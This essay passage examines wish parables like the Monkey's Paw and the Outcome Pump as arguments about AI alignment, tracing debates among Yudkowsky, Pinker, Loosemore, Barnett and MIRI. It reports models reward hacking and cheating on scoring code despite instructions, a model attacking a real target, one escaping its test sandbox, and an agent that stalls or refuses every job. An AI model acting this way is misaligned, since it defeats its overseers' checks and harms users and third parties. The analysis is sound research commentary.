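Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented the Outcome Pump, also wrote the best-known objection to arguing from stories, a 2007 essay that appears on the website Read the Sequences as *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. In it, he complains about people who answered him with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* whenever he brought up advanced AI. He says they didn't believe the films were true but used them like historical cases, as if the events had happened on another planet.

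He gives several reasons why this is a mistake. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a storyteller has to choose one. In his example, a story can't give its hero a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Storytellers also choose what people will enjoy, and he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct wouldn't be much fun to watch. Finally, starting from a story means singling out one possibility without most of the evidence needed to do so. Picking one possibility out of 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits of evidence, each of which halves the number left, and the first 98 only narrow them to four. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* hasn't gathered those 98 bits.

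A wish that turns out well usually makes a dull story, so we would expect many tales about bad wishes no matter how dangerous wishing was. Aladdin does very well out of his genies, but his story isn't evidence that wishing is safe either.

The Outcome Pump is as fictional as the paw, but Yudkowsky states how it works, so readers can check for themselves that an explosion would score higher than a rescue. Jacobs gives no rule that would settle whether the paw had to kill Herbert.

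A more recent attack is Amanda Gefter's Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). It starts with a supposedly true story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 tricked a worker into solving a "prove you're not a robot" puzzle for it. Gefter calls his version "wildly misleading" because the researchers running the test had guided the model. She mainly disputes the idea that AI systems will develop a will to survive. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo tells her that before a system could care about existing, it would need something like a body that it had to keep working to maintain.

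Even if Di Paolo is right, the argument from wishes mostly holds, because it doesn't depend on the machine caring about anything. The Outcome Pump, for example, has no mind. Gefter herself says there is no reason to fear that AIs will develop a will to live and then trick or destroy us, "Unless, of course, we tell them to", and the wish tales are about badly chosen instructions. Her criticism applies better to the idea of a hostile granter. The argument doesn't assume that a machine would be cruel, though a reader could get that idea from "The Monkey's Paw."

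Defenders usually say that the tales only illustrate an argument that has to stand without them. Yudkowsky likewise says that an issue must be argued in its own right, whatever a novelist chose to write. Wiener's argument from game-playing programs and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof both meet this standard, since neither depends on "The Monkey's Paw."

An illustration can still mislead. Yudkowsky warns that whoever sets the terms of a debate has nearly decided its outcome, and the wish tales set some of those terms. They present the problem as a single request by a person who should have known better, which draws attention to the wording of the wish and away from how the granter works or who gave it so much power. The retellers' changes are harmless only while the tale remains an illustration. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can let Midas starve because their theorem doesn't depend on his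 death, but anyone who used his death as evidence would have to explain why he survives in Ovid's version.

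## Would a machine that understands the wish still grant it badly?

Bacchus saw that Midas had chosen badly but granted the wish anyway. In the AI version, readers often instead picture a machine that misunderstands the wish. Critics have long argued that such a machine could not be clever enough to be dangerous.

### Too clever to be so stupid

The psychologist Steven Pinker raises the objection in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), his essay for the collection *Possible Minds*. He mentions the paw, the genie and Midas, then some modern versions. In one, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, an AI told to maximise human happiness puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure.

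Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because the machine would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains but still misunderstand an ordinary request. He says that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, so engineers could hardly build an intelligent machine and forget to include that ability. He adds that the engineers would have to be skilled enough to make an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it.

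To make everyone happy by putting them on a drip, a machine would have to outwit doctors, police forces and armies, which means predicting what people want and how they will react. It would be strange if a machine that could do this couldn't work out that somebody who asks for happiness doesn't want a drip.

Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, finds a contradiction inside the machine as well. A capable AI would know that its concepts have fuzzy edges and that its reasoning can go wrong. If its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan results from a design error, it has good reason to think they may be right, so the disaster happens only if it disregards that possibility.

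Loosemore calls the assumption behind that answer the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Under this doctrine, once the machine has reached a conclusion, it disregards any sign that its reasoning has failed. He thinks no coherent intelligence could follow such a rule while knowing how fallible its own reasoning was. He predicts that a machine designed that way would redesign itself to weigh many loose constraints at once, as human minds do.

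### The genie that doesn't care

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013. His answer, that the genie knows but doesn't care, became the standard one. A superintelligent machine would understand what you meant, perhaps better than you do, but its objective would determine how it used that understanding. In the same way, a chess program that could detect how badly its opponent wanted to win would still play to beat them.

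If Bensinger is right, a machine can say "I don't care" without making a mistake. It can agree that its programmers meant something else and wrote the objective badly. It contradicts itself only if its objective was to do what they meant. Loosemore shows that a sensible machine should accept correction about facts and its own reasoning, but not that it would accept a new objective.

Pinker makes much the same distinction earlier in his essay, when he argues that clever robots would have no reason to seize power. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. If so, a machine could be smart enough to know what somebody wants without wanting to provide it.

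One possible solution is to tell the machine to do what we mean. Loosemore discusses a version of this in which the AI checks its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult people before acting would rewire them before consulting them. That is a good question if the machine must ask first, but it is a weaker reply to the objective Yudkowsky described, because rewiring the programmers to approve of everything would maximise their approval.

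Bensinger's own answer is that programmers have to put "do what we mean" into the system at the start, when it is too simple to understand the phrase. They can't ask the finished superintelligence how they should have written the first version. This is a problem with the designer's wish, the objective set by a developer, and Bensinger assumes that the objective comes before the understanding.

### What language models changed

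Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, reversed that order. Developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of text, then to follow instructions, so the models can already interpret an ordinary request before anyone gives them a task.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI should admit that this was good news. He separates two tasks. One is to build something people can consult that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. The other is to make a powerful AI act on those judgments. He reads MIRI's older work as treating both as hard. But anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer, and GPT-4 also generally did what its users meant. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI had called the broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room when Mickey Mouse has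 it fill a cauldron, a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI, but Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

He was careful to say that MIRI had never expected AI to fail to understand human values, and that he was not claiming GPT-4 cared about them.

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into the AI's preferences, and that only the second had ever been the hard part. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be a real component, but they were never the obstacle. In May 2024 he added a note to his essay on the Outcome Pump, saying that the complexity of human wishes matters because of what a superintelligence would have to *want*, and that he never doubted it could understand them. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky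 was arguing against a position Barnett didn't hold.

Other people in the discussion found a real disagreement beneath the misunderstanding. One pointed out that a very short program could telephone a random stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that would make a superintelligence safe. Another replied that the stranger would be slow and know nothing about the decision, whereas developers could build a language model into the system and have it judge every step. The second commenter is right about the difference, but the optimiser can exploit a judge inside the system, because a search for whatever the judge rates highest will also find options that the judge wrongly rates highly.

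MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a fairly harmless example from OpenAI. The company used a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers during training) that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI used some of their outputs to train new models. Soon several models were mentioning creatures repeatedly, although each could presumably have identified these mentions as irrelevant to the user's request.

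I think Barnett is right about the user's wish, and that literal misreadings of plain requests are much less of a worry than the tales suggest. His argument is weaker for the designer's wish, because developers still have to turn a model's good judgment into the goal that it or another model pursues.

### Perhaps nobody gets to make a wish

A different criticism is that the parable is too hopeful. Midas's words at least determined what happened to him. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), which argues that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, says that developers of such a system wouldn't have even that much control.

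MIRI distinguishes *outer alignment*, picking the right goal for an AI, from *inner alignment*, getting a chosen goal into the AI at all. It compares outer alignment to "be careful what you wish for" stories, and inner alignment to stories in which somebody summons a demon that doesn't do as it is told. MIRI regards both problems as unsolved but considers inner alignment more fundamental, because developers are nowhere near being able to "make wishes" with a superintelligence.

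Developers train a modern AI system by choosing a score rather than writing an objective into it. An automatic process then repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to raise that score. Suppose the developers reward answers that people approve of. The system might end up trying to be helpful, or it might end up flattering people. As long as both tendencies produce the same answers in training, they earn the same score, and the developers may discover which one the system has only when circumstances change.

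MIRI's main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which served that end until junk food appeared. Learning about the original "objective" doesn't change anyone's tastes. Barnett quotes an older MIRI document's observation that people don't give up contraceptives when they find out why natural selection made sex pleasurable.

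The comparison is suggestive, but it leaves out some of what developers can do. They can inspect a model partway through training and try again, which was not possible with natural selection. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have made them desire, whereas a language model has learned a great deal about what people want. MIRI accepts that machine learning is much less random than evolution but thinks the resemblance is close enough.

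*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that MIRI's standard for AI motivations is too strict. It agrees that an AI pursuing its own long-term goals as hard as possible would need almost exactly the right goals. But developers could instead aim for a system that follows instructions safely, and such a system could have somewhat odd motives without causing a disaster. The first AI resembles the Outcome Pump, and the second a slightly eccentric firefighter. MIRI would answer that long, difficult jobs require a system that keeps pushing past obstacles, including people, so a system built for harder work would be more like the pump.

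### What models did in 2025 and 2026

This dispute was hard to test when the only examples were imaginary. Now researchers can give a model a task, see what it does, and then ask it whether that was what the user wanted.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives models tasks that software scores automatically. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models from several developers were *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. Some exploited bugs in the scoring code and others subverted the task setup, which earned them impossibly high scores. When METR asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed that they could tell users did not want them.

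Pinker's objection doesn't fit these results well, because the models cheated even though they understood the request, at least well enough to describe the misbehaviour correctly. Why they cheated is less clear. A model that condemns cheating when asked may not have made that judgment while writing the code, so "knows but doesn't care" could overstate how much it knew at the time.

More careful wording didn't reliably help either. In a comparison MIRI reports, the original prompt led to reward hacking 80% of the time. When the prompt also asked for only the methods the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%. The rise could be chance if there were few runs, but there is no sign that the added request helped. A small follow-up, *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, tried five models in four scenarios, some adapted from METR and another research group, Palisade,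 and had one of the five, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge the results. OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, often after being told not to. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 hacked less than the slightly older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the behaviour varies a good deal between models.

In these cases the user's wish was clear, and the problem started earlier. A likely explanation is that developers had rewarded the models for high scores on automatically checked tasks, and that cheating sometimes earned the reward. If so, the flaw was in the designer's wish, and no prompt from the user can reliably fix it.

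Reward hacking usually affects only test scores. In October 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on replays of a July incident in which a model under test had attacked a real outside target. Telling the model that the target was real did not lower the attack rate, even though the model often called attacking harmful when asked separately. Here too, the model could give the right answer but didn't act on it. Another possible explanation is that the model didn't believe what it was told and took the target for part of a test. The failure would then come partly from misunderstanding the situation, though not the request.

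Neither result shows what the models were aiming at. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Serving the user and pleasing the *grader*, meaning whatever scores the model's work, usually call for the same action. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, therefore taught versions of o3 that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another, then looked at which side each version took. The versions came from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and the later ones sided more with the grader.

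This is the best evidence of the three about motive, because it tracks a change during training and doesn't rely on the model's self-reports. It also shows the developers' wish coming true in the wrong way. They set up the grader to represent what they wanted, and training produced models that increasingly favored the grader over the developers.

The experiment only partly supports MIRI's claim that training instils unpredictable goals. Pleasing the grader is about the most predictable goal a model could learn, and it is closer to the Midas story than to the summoned demon. But the models had to choose between sides the researchers picked, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a stranger goal. It also covered only one training run, without safety training, so it can't show how strongly the finished o3 favoured graders.

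### Measuring how genie-like a system is

In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (July 2026), computer security writers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose a test based on the parable. It would measure the gap between what a user asked an AI agent to do and what the agent did. An *agent* here is a model that can take actions, such as sending email or spending money. “Genie coefficient” is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality.

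Their standard is the law's "reasonable person." Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't expect a bag of raw beans, or a cup snatched from a stranger, and doesn't need to say so. Human judges would have to decide whether the agent did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean.

Schneier and Raghavan describe two ways a genie can fail. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the Greek god, takes the request too literally, such as by changing your phone number when you ask it to deal with spam calls. A "golem" genie, named after the clay guardian of Jewish legend, does the right thing but causes harm along the way. Asked for a concert ticket, it poses as millions of buyers and crowds out everyone else. These types correspond closely to literal misreading and harmful means, and the essay says one botched job can involve both. The scheme doesn't cover hostile granters or ordinary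 errors, such as fetching the wrong quarter's figures.

Small-scale golem genies already exist. Schneier and Raghavan's *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026) cites an agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

To catch this behaviour, testers would give the agent tasks that each include a tempting shortcut a reasonable person would reject. Some tasks would be impossible to do honestly. The agent would work in a walled-off copy of a real system, with real tools it could misuse. Testers would also vary the *harness*, the software around a model that controls its tools and how freely it can act, because the same model may behave well in one and badly in another.

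The scoring matters as much as the tasks. Schneier and Raghavan want to weight failures by the harm they would cause and judge agents by their worst behaviour, though they give no formula. Invented figures for three agents, each given 100 jobs, show why.

| Agent | Genie-like failures | Total harm | Worst single harm | Jobs done properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 90 |
| B | 1 | 50 | 50 | 99 |
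| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's failures are all trivial, while B's single failure might be an emptied bank account, yet a simple count of failures makes B look ten times safer. C has a perfect record because it refuses every job or asks questions until the user gives up. Schneier and Raghavan therefore say that a test must not measure genie behaviour in isolation, and C would need a penalty for getting nothing done. That penalty would be hard to set, because it has to discourage stalling but still allow useful questions, such as one about food that would have saved Midas.

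The proposal also depends on the walled-off copy staying walled off, and Schneier and Raghavan themselves describe how an OpenAI model broke out of its isolated test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company to steal the answers. A good score would also be weak evidence of good motives, because a model that had learned to please graders might behave well whenever it recognised that it was being tested.

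They also hope the measure could help assign blame. If an agent violates the reasonable meaning of an instruction, they say, the misbehaviour is the AI's, not the user's. A commenter on Schneier's blog objected that people who choose a tool they know to be unreliable are responsible for what it does, just as a construction company is responsible if it builds a bridge from bad steel. The objection has some force, since an AI can't pay damages. But the same reasoning applies at least as well to the steel supplier, whose counterpart here is the AI's developer.

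In July, Schneier and Raghavan wrote that researchers had separate tests for reward hacking in coding agents and for unpredictable behaviour in customer support agents, but that nothing yet connected such work. In September they still described the Genie coefficient as a proposal and reported no scores. Apparently nobody has published a score for any model yet.
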